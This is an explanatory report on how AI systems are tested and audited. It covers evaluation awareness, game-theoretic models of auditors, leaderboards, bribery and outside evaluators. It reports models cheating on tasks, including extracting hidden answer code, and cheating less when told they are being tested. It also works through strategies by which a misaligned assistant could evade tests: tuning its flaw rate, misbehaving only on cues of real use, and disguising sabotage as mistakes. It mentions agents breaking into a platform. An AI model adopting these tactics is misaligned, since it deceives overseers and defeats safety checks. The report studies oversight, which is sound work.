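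The evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

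A system that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In the study by Hsu and Arnesen, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The test measured whether models heeded warnings. Models that guessed this succeeded 61 percent of the time, but those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 23 percent. Evaluation awareness can therefore raise the false-fail rate too, so a principal cannot correct for it by marking every score down.

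*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to judge whether a model was safe because the model's outputs too often stated that it was being tested. A principal can also look for tests that are harder for models to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how easily models can identify a given benchmark as a test.

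### When more tests stop helping

Kovařík and colleagues ask what happens if a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, chooses its behaviour with the tests in mind. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if the company never catches it writing insecure code. The company initially thinks the assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not.

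If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1 percent of tasks, it would almost never pass all of 1,000 tests. An assistant with a clean record would then have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned. But if a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test, it would write secure code in every one, and testers would learn nothing from the results.

Now suppose it cannot tell tests from real tasks at all. It can only choose a single probability p of writing insecure code, which applies to both. If it gains 1 from each flaw in real use and nothing otherwise, it chooses p to maximise

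(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, and if released it leaves about 10 flaws in the company's code. With 2,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would halve p and leave only about 5 flaws if released, but it would be no easier to catch, because it would still have a 37 percent chance of passing every test.

The result changes again if some real tasks contain a clear sign that they are real. Suppose 1 percent do and no test does. In the same model, 20 tests would catch a misaligned assistant 54 percent of the time. With 99 tests or more, the assistant's best strategy is to behave perfectly until it sees the sign. It then passes every test and leaves flaws in the 100 real tasks that carry the sign. Longer testing still reduces the average number of flaws, from about 220 with 20 tests to 100 with 99, but tests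 beyond 99 reduce it no further.

If tests contain signs that they are tests and real tasks do not, the assistant misbehaves whenever it sees no such signs. A few well-disguised tests can then catch it.

### Keeping the system uncertain

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, are more optimistic about testing if a system is uncertain whether a task is real. The principal can create this uncertainty by running fresh copies of the system that don't remember earlier tests.

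In the model, a misaligned system gains R when it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 when it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the principal never releases it. If it behaves well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, release leaves it worse off on average than never being released. If R is 9, that limit is 90 percent.

The limit allows the principal to *screen* the system, because even a 90 percent chance of behaving well makes a long perfect record unlikely. If the principal demands a perfect record over N tests, the system's best strategy is to behave well with probability

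N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R at 9, it passes 20 tests in a row about 5 percent of the time, and 50 tests about 0.2 percent of the time. In the coding example, the chance stayed at 37 percent because the assistant lost nothing by behaving well. So the power of a longer test depends on how much a misaligned system would give up by behaving well in real use, which the principal usually doesn't know.

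The principal can also *discipline* the system by releasing it if it behaves well in a large enough share of tests. Suppose R is 19 and the required share is just under 95 percent. A misaligned system would behave well about that often in the tests, and also in real use, because it cannot tell the two apart. If good behaviour is worth 10 to the principal and bad behaviour is worth −100, releasing the system is worth 4.5 on average.

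Disciplining requires the principal to commit to acting on the test results. If the principal expects to gain by releasing even a misaligned system, it will be tempted to release it whatever the tests show, and then the system has no reason to behave well. Screening works without commitment, but only if the system cannot remember its earlier tests. If it can remember them and the principal cannot commit, testing is worthless in the model.

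Chen and colleagues also show that screening still works when the system sees some clues, as long as every clue it might see in real use also appears regularly in tests. The coding example with the telltale 1 percent of tasks fails this condition. Making tests realistic can therefore matter more than running more of them, which favors drawing test cases from real use, as the sealed audit does.

### Submitting many versions and publishing one

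A developer can make many versions of an AI system cheaply, which makes it easier to keep testing until one does well. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

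Luck inflates the best score just as it inflates the highest of several credit ratings. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, luck raises the best of two scores by an average of 0.56s, the best of ten by 1.54s and the best of 27 by 2.0s.

Singh and colleagues measured the error by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The stated margins of error were about 21 points, so s is about 11 if these are the usual 95 percent margins. The table applies this to identical copies. Its last column gives the equivalent for an unsafe system in the running example, assuming honest testers make independent errors and the principal sees only a pass.

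| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 10% |
| 2 | 6 points | 19% |
| 10 | 17 points | 65% |
| 27 | 22 points | 94% |

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is genuine. If their true quality varies as much as the error does, the highest-scoring of 27 variants is about 31 points above the average, and half of that gap is luck. Singh and colleagues' simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

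Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have a conflict of interest of their own. The researchers recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. A reader who knew how many variants a developer had tested could at least allow for the luck.

### Doctored answers

A developer can also connect the tester to a different system from the one the public uses. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, examines online platforms that give auditors a special interface. *Fairwashing* is the paper's term for sending fair-looking answers through this interface while treating some users unfairly. If the auditor has no other source, no number of questions can reveal the deception. A recheck through the same interface would therefore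 have no chance of exposing it, compared with the 70 percent chance in the running example.

The paper proposes comparing the platform's answers with a second source that the platform does not control, such as the website ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In the paper's simulation, a model predicts who earns more than $50,000, and it gives women a favourable result only 24 percent as often as it gives men one. The standard requires at least 80 percent. To appear to meet it, the platform has to change 32 percent of women's unfavourable results on the audit interface.

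The public source does not state people's gender, so the auditor guesses it from first names and is right 94 percent of the time. Even an honest platform would therefore produce some mismatches. The auditor accuses the platform only if the number of mismatches exceeds a threshold that an honest platform would exceed about 5 percent of the time.

With 750 queries, 127 of them cross-checks, the auditor catches the platform 70 percent of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, it catches the platform every time. Detection also rises steeply as the accuracy of the guesses improves from about 94 to 96 percent. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' formula gives almost certain detection even with 127 cross-checks, so the shape of these curves is more reliable than the exact percentages.

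Cross-checks leave fewer queries for measuring fairness. They also fail if the platform supplies the data that the auditor uses to estimate how often mismatches occur without deception. The platform can then inflate that rate until the mismatches caused by its deception look like ordinary error.

For AI systems, this method works best after release, when a tester can pose as an ordinary customer. Before release, there is often no public version to compare with, so the principal needs some other proof that the tester examined the right system.

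### Preparing a system for the test

The developer can also adapt the system itself to the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing this data from none to 70 percent of the training mix raised the model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) distinguishes *manipulation*, which changes only how the tested party appears, from *investment*, which improves the party itself. It studies a principal with two criteria, such as a bank regulator that requires enough cash-like assets and not too much debt. A bank tested on one criterion at a time can buy cash-like assets for the first test and sell them before the second. It cannot do this if it has to pass both tests at once.

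When the tested party really improves, the principal should run both tests together and set each at the standard it actually wants. Anyone who passes then meets both criteria. Running the tests in a random order can sometimes work as well.

When the tested party only manipulates, Qiu and Shan find that the tests should be stricter than the real standard and come in a fixed, known order. The strict tests keep out every unqualified candidate, but they also make it harder for qualified candidates to pass. Knowing the order helps qualified candidates prepare for each test, so fewer of them fail. This result assumes a principal who will not accept a single unqualified candidate, and the principal in the running example is less strict.

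Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing Under Strategic Manipulation*, add that a principal who first asks candidates about themselves and adapts the tests to their answers can select every qualified candidate. They also find that the value of controlling the order of the tests depends on who takes them and how strict they are. A principal testing an AI system may not know which case applies, because the same extra training could fix a fault or merely hide it.

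How intensively to test is a separate choice. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who keeps a worker on probation until a test shows whether the worker is good or bad. A bad worker can imitate a good one, at a cost. If the tests are too informative, imitation becomes worth the cost and the employer learns nothing. The tests therefore have to satisfy

pass rate × gain from passing + fail rate × loss from failing ≤ cost of imitation

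Here the pass rate is how often a good worker would produce a conclusive success, and the fail rate is how often a bad one would produce a conclusive failure. Suppose being hired is worth 1 to the worker, being fired is worth −1, and imitation lowers its payoff by 1.6 a year. An employer who looks equally hard for successes and failures can then expect at most 0.8 conclusive results a year, so it waits at least 15 months on average. If imitation lowers the payoff by only 0.16 a year, the average wait is more than 12 years.

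If a bad worker can imitate a good one at a low enough cost, the employer should decide immediately rather than test. Suppose a good worker is worth 1 to the employer, a bad one costs 1, and a year of probation costs 0.25. Testing is then worthwhile only if imitation costs the bad worker more than 1 a year. An AI system that recognises tests may lose almost nothing by imitating a safe one, in which case testing is rarely useful in this model.

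When imitating a good worker is very burdensome and probation is not, the employer should look only for failures if it thinks the worker is probably bad, and only for successes if it thinks the worker is probably good. A bad worker who expects to be fired has little to lose by failing, so even a strong test for failure gives them little reason to imitate a good one. An employer who cannot commit tests less intensely as probation continues, while one who can commit keeps the intensity constant.

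### When the score depends on judgement

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon* (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

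| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that cheats has not done the task as intended, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure, but it may still have the skill to do so, which is a reason to count it as a success. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids that question but, as METR notes, removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR published all three figures and did not consider any of them a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

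A tester who wanted to please a developer could have published only the figure that suited the developer best. That might be the highest figure if the developer wanted to advertise the model's skill, or the lowest if a high score would bring extra safety requirements. Rechecking the test records would not reveal whether the tester chose the scoring rule honestly or for a bribe, because the records and the report would be the same in either case.

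This latitude lowers the detection probability. Suppose an overseer can prove only one in five of the false passes it finds, because the rest could be honest differences of opinion. The chance that a recheck proves a false pass then falls from 70 to 14 percent. With 20 percent of passes rechecked, the penalties needed to deter a bribe worth 20 rise from about 143 to about 714.

Punishing every tester whom a second expert contradicts would be worse. If the second expert contradicts 30 percent of honest passes and 70 percent of bribed ones, and 2 percent of all passes are bribed, about 95 percent of the punished testers would be innocent.

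Two judges can differ considerably even when both act in good faith. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes an experiment in which two AI models of nearly equal standing, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played rival evaluation companies. Each wrote training answers for one new model, and both then compared the two new models' responses to 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 50.7 percent of cases, while Claude preferred that model in only 39.1 percent. Some real evaluators also sell training data to companies whose models they rank, so a similar bias could favour their customers even if the evaluators are honest.

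A principal can reduce the tester's latitude by fixing the scoring rule before the test and requiring the tester to report the results under any reasonable alternative. METR had a usual rule, so readers would have noticed if it had used another without saying so. But no rule covers every choice a tester makes, such as how to word the instructions, which METR thinks can affect how often a model cheats.

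### Changes and harms after the test

A test report describes one version of a system, but developers update AI systems often. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one the public could use. Kovařík and colleagues give an older example from Hewlett-Packard, whose printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them months after a software update. The company had programmed this delay, which made the change harder to detect.

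Even updates made in good faith make a report less useful over time. In the running example, a system that has just passed has a 4.3 percent chance of being unsafe, and the principal should stop using it if that chance rises above 9.1 percent. If each update has a 2 percent chance of making a safe system unsafe and never repairs an unsafe one, the chance passes 9.1 percent at the third update. The principal would then need a new test, or a rule that the developer may not make important changes without retesting.

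A corrupt tester can also blame later updates when a system causes harm. Unless the overseer has kept a copy of the tested version, the tester can claim that version was safe, and a developer that paid the bribe has no reason to contradict this.

Some harm is hard to recognise. A weakness that a coding assistant deliberately leaves in a program may look like an ordinary mistake. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could limit itself to harm of this kind, which testers would either miss or blame on something else. They would not catch such a system however many tests they ran, and a record of its accidents would not reveal it either.

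Delay weakens penalties too. Suppose an overseer relies on accidents instead of rechecks to expose false passes, and a false pass has a 14 percent chance of causing harm that someone traces back to it. If the harm appears immediately, penalties of 143 deter a bribe worth 20. If it takes five years to appear, the penalties have to be about 230 at an interest rate of 10 percent, and the testing firm may no longer exist by then. If investigators can also trace only half as many of the harms, the penalties have to double to about 460.

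## What do formal models of AI auditing predict?

Economists developed most of the theory with tax collectors, police officers and accountants in mind. Since 2024, researchers have also built models of AI auditing. Five of these models each have a different kind of tester: private firms paid by a government, a company that runs benchmarks, an AI model, a regulator, and a committee whose members put down deposits. The models mostly explain why a tester might stop looking for faults. Only the committee model includes bribes from a developer, and it assumes that the members holding most of the voting power stay honest.

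### Paying auditors to stay alert

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants careful auditors but cannot tell them from careless ones. The players are 50 audit firms and 50 AI companies. Careful auditing costs a firm 1 unit more than careless auditing and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while careless auditing catches none. The companies race to bring out a new product. A company that skips safety precautions works faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding whether to take precautions.

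The government can offer a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or it can pay every auditor and take the money back from those who missed an unsafe company. Bova et al. call the second scheme a *vigilant incentive*, and they set the payment at 1.2 in both schemes.

Suppose careful auditing is enough to make companies take precautions. Under the bounty, a careful auditor then catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent on auditing, while a careless one breaks even. Auditors therefore don't invest in careful auditing, and companies stay unsafe. A larger bounty does not help, because a careful auditor never collects it. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 and has 0.2 left after costs. A careless one has to return the payment and is left with nothing, so auditors do better by being careful.

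The bounty fails because companies can tell careful auditors from careless ones. If they could not, they would be unable to submit unsafe work only to careless auditors, and a large bounty would have some effect. With a bounty of 10, careful auditing would be worthwhile whenever more than about 17 percent of companies were unsafe. The result would resemble the earlier case in which an overseer decides on each recheck separately and some cheating always remains.

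The vigilant incentive relies on the government finding out every time an auditor misses an unsafe company. If it found out only 14 percent of the time, as in the running example, a careless auditor would usually keep the payment. The payment would then have to be more than about 7 (1 / 0.14), instead of just over 1. Bova et al. accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently.

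Firms in the model copy others who are doing better rather than working out their best strategy, so behaviour can drift. Under the vigilant incentive, many but not all auditors become careful. Once every company is safe, a careless auditor keeps the full 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so carelessness spreads until some companies become unsafe again. Mixing in bounties makes this worse, and the scheme collapses if they make up 20 percent of the payments. The scheme also works less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a problem if only a few companies build the most advanced systems.

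Careful auditing can also slow companies too much. When auditors catch an unsafe company, they slow it to half the speed of a safe one. The model counts this as a loss, called *overregulation*, wherever the benefit of speed outweighs the risk. The vigilant incentive limits this loss. Where auditors cannot deter anyone, they would miss so many unsafe companies and have to return so many payments that they give up. A government agency with the same 60 percent detection rate never gives up, so it deters more unsafe work but also causes much more overregulation.

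The size of this loss depends on the model's lenient treatment of risk. In the basic model, society's interest is the sum of the companies' profits, and a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, society prefers precautions only when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. The threshold rises to 75 percent if skipping them makes the company four times as fast. In an illustrative example about language models, with a risk of around 50 percent and a fourfold gain in speed, Bova et al. conclude that auditing would mainly lead to overregulation. Auditing looks considerably better when they add harm to outsiders worth 20 percent of the technology's benefits, though the model uses no field data in either case.

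### An evaluator that sells access

Bova et al. leave out bias, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an evaluator that earns money from the companies it ranks. Each month for 40 months, six AI companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes their scores, 51 groups of customers choose between the companies, and funders, a regulator and the media react. High scores bring companies customers and funding, though their payoffs don't follow a fixed formula. In some runs, all decisions follow simple rules, while in others language models play the companies, the funders and the regulator.

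In the case on evaluator capture, the evaluator charges companies for extra attempts at its tests and counts only the best attempt. Any company that pays also gets early information about what a new test rewards, which moves its estimate 70 percent of the way to the true answer. Some companies have a rich parent company that helps with the fees.

Dave and colleagues ran this case twice with language models and compared each run with a matching one in which the evaluator sold nothing. On average, the leading company's market share fell by 3.7 percentage points, while a rival called Apex gained 8.1. Apex also cut the share of its budget spent on safety by 2.2 points, and the average safety share across all six companies fell by 1.1. The gap between the published scores and what customers got widened by about 0.01, on a scale where typical scores are around 0.7.

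The market became more concentrated in the 30 rule-based runs and less concentrated in the two runs with language models. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, and two runs can only suggest a direction.

Dave and colleagues chose the 70 percent figure so that the effect of early access would stand out from random variation. They also removed the usual three-month delay before results appear, which gives extra attempts the greatest possible influence. The companies' budgets for buying attempts are assumptions as well. Some other settings draw on real data, such as records of AI incidents, but nobody has compared the simulated market with a real one. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

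None of the changes lets the evaluator falsify a score, so there is no falsified score for a recheck to find. The extra attempts inflate scores the same way private testing does on Chatbot Arena.

The main study in the same paper examines a legitimate choice that evaluators make, whether to keep their test questions secret. Secrecy should stop developers from training for the test. In the runs with language models, making every test secret narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. One of the three was a clinical reasoning test meant to reward mainly knowledge. Its secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the companies were stronger, so scores rose although customers were no better served.

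This happened because the secret versions measured a different mix of skills from the public ones. When Dave and colleagues kept the mix the same, the consistent pattern disappeared. They did not check whether real secret tests differ in this way, but a principal could ask an evaluator for evidence that its secret questions match the public description.

### When the auditor is an AI model

Human checking is expensive, so a principal may want one AI model to check another. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides which answers to send for closer inspection. Both are AI models, so they are trained with rewards and penalties instead of being paid. A reward makes a behaviour more frequent and a penalty makes it less frequent, whether or not the model reasons about them.

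The solver gains Ω from a persuasive but wrong answer. When the auditor inspects an answer, a good one earns the solver D more than a bad one. The auditor earns C for catching a bad answer, loses F for a false alarm and pays A for each inspection. The two are in balance when

share of answers inspected = Ω / D

share of good answers = (C − A) / (C + F)

For example, if Ω is 2, D is 10, C is 9, and A and F are both 1, the auditor inspects 20 percent of answers, and 80 percent of answers are good. If a heavier penalty for bad answers doubles D to 20, the auditor inspects only 10 percent, and the share of good answers stays at 80 percent, as with the overseer who cannot commit to rechecks. Raising C, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 9 to 19 would increase that share to 90 percent.

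But models in training change their behaviour gradually and may not settle at this balance. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training. A controller tries eight reward schemes and increasingly uses the ones that have recently worked well.

They tested this on programming tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could accept the program or write a test meant to expose a bug. With changing rewards, the share of tasks on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 percent. The share stayed at about 60 percent with fixed rewards and when they trained the solver alone.

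On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for one trained with a simple fixed reward. However, the solver trained with changing rewards declined more often and solved fewer tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. The main results also measure the solver's errors and do not directly test whether heavier penalties make an auditor inspect less.

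The researchers could run every program against known tests, so they could reward the auditor for being right. This would be much harder for a principal that relies on an auditor because it cannot judge the answers itself. The paper mentions collusion between AI models as a reason to design both sets of rewards together, but its basic model does not include bribes or secret deals.

### Better compliance can be harder to police

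Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study a regulator that does its own testing. A company must remove people's data from an AI model on request, a process called *machine unlearning*. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to leave a trace of the data. The company chooses the size of the trace, ε, and the regulator chooses the number of tests, m, each without seeing the other's choice.

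The company's payoff is the model's performance minus the expected fine and the cost of having to remove the data properly after failing. The regulator keeps the fines and pays for the tests, and it also values thorough removal. One failed test is enough for a fine. In the main analysis, the chance of detection is

1 − e^(−mε)

If the fine is p and each test costs c, the regulator's best number of tests is

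m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

as long as ε is above c/p, and zero otherwise. The table shows the results for a fine of 100 and a cost of 1 per test.

| Size of the trace (ε) | Best number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.027 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 90% |
| 1 | 5 | 99% |

If the company removes almost everything, tests rarely find a trace and the fines do not cover the cost of testing, so the regulator stops. It tests most when the trace is small but still worth looking for. When the trace is large, a few tests are enough.

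In theory, more deletion requests make thorough removal more damaging to the AI model, so the company leaves a larger trace of the deleted data. Oddly, beyond a certain point, the regulator can respond by testing less. Lin and colleagues consider this consistent with a recent fall in audits in China while deletion requests were growing. But a staff shortage at the regulator could also explain such a fall, and in the formal model, the fall in testing goes with worse compliance.

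The formula assumes that the regulator always uses the best possible test, that the tests make independent errors and that false alarms are negligible. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests on one model may share errors, which would make extra tests less useful. They show that their main conclusions still hold with some false alarms, but these could seriously harm honest companies. If each test had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a company that had removed everything would have an 85 percent chance of wrongly failing when tested 37 times.

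They also find that the regulator does better by announcing its testing effort in advance. An announcement can make the company remove more data, but a company cannot respond to effort it does not see, so a regulator that tests in secret chooses the number of tests only for the fines they bring in. In their experiments, the company gains from the announcement too. The experiments use real datasets to measure how removing data affects a model's performance, but they include no real audits. In the formal model, the regulator cannot be bribed.

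### Deposits that auditors can lose

The committee model applies to *skills*, packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI assistants. Anyone can publish one, and a malicious skill can take control of what the assistant does. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, cite a scan of 3,984 skills on one marketplace that found security problems in 37 percent of them. Their system, SIGIL, has a committee check each skill before publication:

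1. The developer submits the skill and pays a fee that funds the audit.
2. At least five auditors put down deposits, examine the skill by any method they like and vote on whether it is safe.
3. The system weights each vote by the auditor's reputation and approves the skill if "safe" receives at least 60 percent of the weight.
4. Auditors who voted with the result earn a reward, and those who voted against it lose part of their deposit.
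5. If a later audit shows that an approved skill was malicious, the auditors who approved it lose money and reputation.

The system then checks that any skill an assistant loads is identical to the version the committee approved, so a developer cannot change it after the audit.

If R is the standard reward, an auditor with the highest reputation earns up to R for voting with the result, and a newcomer earns a tenth of that. Either loses 2R for voting against it. Ignoring the system's own cut, a newcomer must be more than 95 percent sure of matching the result to expect a gain from voting, and a top auditor must be more than 67 percent sure. So an auditor who spots a fault that the others have probably missed has a reason to keep quiet.

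A later audit may compensate such an auditor. Suppose the five auditors have equal reputations, four approve a malicious skill, and the dissenter loses 2R. If the later audit finds that the skill is malicious, each of the four loses 2R, and the dissenter receives 40 percent of the total, or 3.2R. But if two auditors dissented, each would get back only 1.2R of the 2R they lost. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and add a reputation bonus to help offset it. Another 30 percent of the total goes to whoever supplied the evidence, which gives outsiders a reason to look for malicious skills.

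Shen and colleagues report that honest auditing is the only equilibrium, even if developers can offer bribes. They assume that an attacker cannot corrupt the auditors who hold most of the reputation, so a bribed auditor expects to be outvoted and lose 2R.

Without it, bribery could be cheap. A developer who bribed three of the five auditors would control the result, so those three would collect their normal rewards and lose money only if someone later exposed the skill. If that happened 14 percent of the time, each would expect to lose 0.28R. Bribes totalling 0.84R would cover all three expected losses, compared with the 5R the developer already pays for the audit. A loss of reputation would raise the price by an amount that depends on what future audits are worth to the auditors.

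Shen and colleagues tested the system on 1,079 real skills. The committee classified 97.6 percent correctly and missed 1.5 percent of the malicious ones, and its accuracy was stable when 20 to 40 percent of auditors colluded. This shows that the committee can recognise bad skills while most of its members are honest. The evidence that the deposits keep them honest comes from game theory and a 600-round simulation, with no real auditors risking their own money.

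### Adding a bribe to the models

The table compares how the tester can fail in each model and what real data the model uses.

| Model | Tester | How the tester can fail | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bova et al. | Private auditors | Too little effort | None |
| Dave and colleagues | A company that runs benchmarks | Sells extra attempts and early information | Used for some settings |
| Agarwal and colleagues | An AI model | Too few inspections | Programming tasks |
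| Lin and colleagues | A regulator | Too few tests | Data-removal experiments |
| Shen and colleagues | A committee with deposits | Careless votes, bribes and collusion | 1,079 skills |

Bova et al., Agarwal et al., and Lin et al. all find that a tester rewarded for catching faults has less incentive to look when faults are rare. They recommend different remedies: paying auditors for being ready to catch faults, adjusting the rewards over time, and announcing the amount of testing in advance.

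The models seem to disagree about whether a developer should know how careful its tester is. In Bova et al.'s model, this knowledge ruins the bounty, while Lin and colleagues find that it helps the regulator. The results differ because an auditor paid only for catches loses income by deterring unsafe work, whereas Lin and colleagues' regulator also values compliance. Their formulas imply that if the regulator cared only about fines, it would run fewer tests when it announced the number than when it kept the number secret, so that companies would leave larger traces.

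If auditors can be bribed, the government has to pay them much more. A careful auditor under the vigilant incentive ends up with 0.2, so any bribe above 0.2 would make it stop looking, even if the government is certain to take back its payment. In the same units, winning the race is worth 100 per period to an AI company. To make the auditor refuse a bribe of 20, the government would have to pay at least 21 if it discovered every missed case, and 150 if it discovered only 14 percent of them.

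Bova et al. recognise that an AI company could offer auditors rewards that outweigh any from the government, but they leave collusion to later work. They argue that a market with many auditors is harder to capture than a single regulator, because a company would have to collude with most of the auditors it might work with. That protection depends on how companies and auditors are matched, since a company that chooses its own auditor needs only one that is willing to collude.

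## How independent are outside evaluators of frontier AI?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, choose their own outside evaluators. Most of these evaluators are small, and many are nonprofits. METR, which measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce studies how well a company's tests capture behaviour such as deception. Governments have their own evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The consulting company Accenture recently entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business.

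Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take on *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. The table describes five arrangements as of late November.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sets access? | Who controls publication? | Other business or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can redact | Free use of AI models, social ties |
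| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic has more say than over METR | Joint group promoting Anthropic's products |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Apollo, but OpenAI can redact | Earlier joint research |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, but OpenAI can redact | Second assessment planned for 2027 |
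| UK AI Security Institute | The government, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | The company, by agreement | The institute publishes some results, companies others | Government agreements with AI companies |

### Money, access and time

METR takes no payment from AI companies. It lists foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It can afford to refuse this money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months this year, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026).

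METR refuses fees from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive, and it needs their permission to study unreleased ones. METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (WFAE, 2026). Refusing fees therefore removes one possible bribe, but a company can still reward a friendly evaluator with access.

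Taxpayers fund the British institute, so no AI company can cut its budget, but the institute still needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

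The British government also has interests besides safety. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their AI in public services. Its institute also funds METR, so a principal who has a report from each should not assume that the two testers are independent of each other.

Companies also decide how long a test can last. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release. WFAE reports that it received four and reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

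In the running example, a short test by an honest evaluator could raise the false-pass rate as much as a corrupt tester would, without the developer having to bribe anyone.

Evaluators have gained more control over what they publish. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says nobody should call that work an audit. In September 2026, METR reviewed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic could edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

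Control over publication matters more for frontier AI than in the running example. In the example, the principal refuses any system without a pass, so a developer gains nothing by suppressing a fail. A frontier AI company can usually release a model without anyone's pass, and if it suppresses a bad report, the public cannot tell that a test took place.

### The September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

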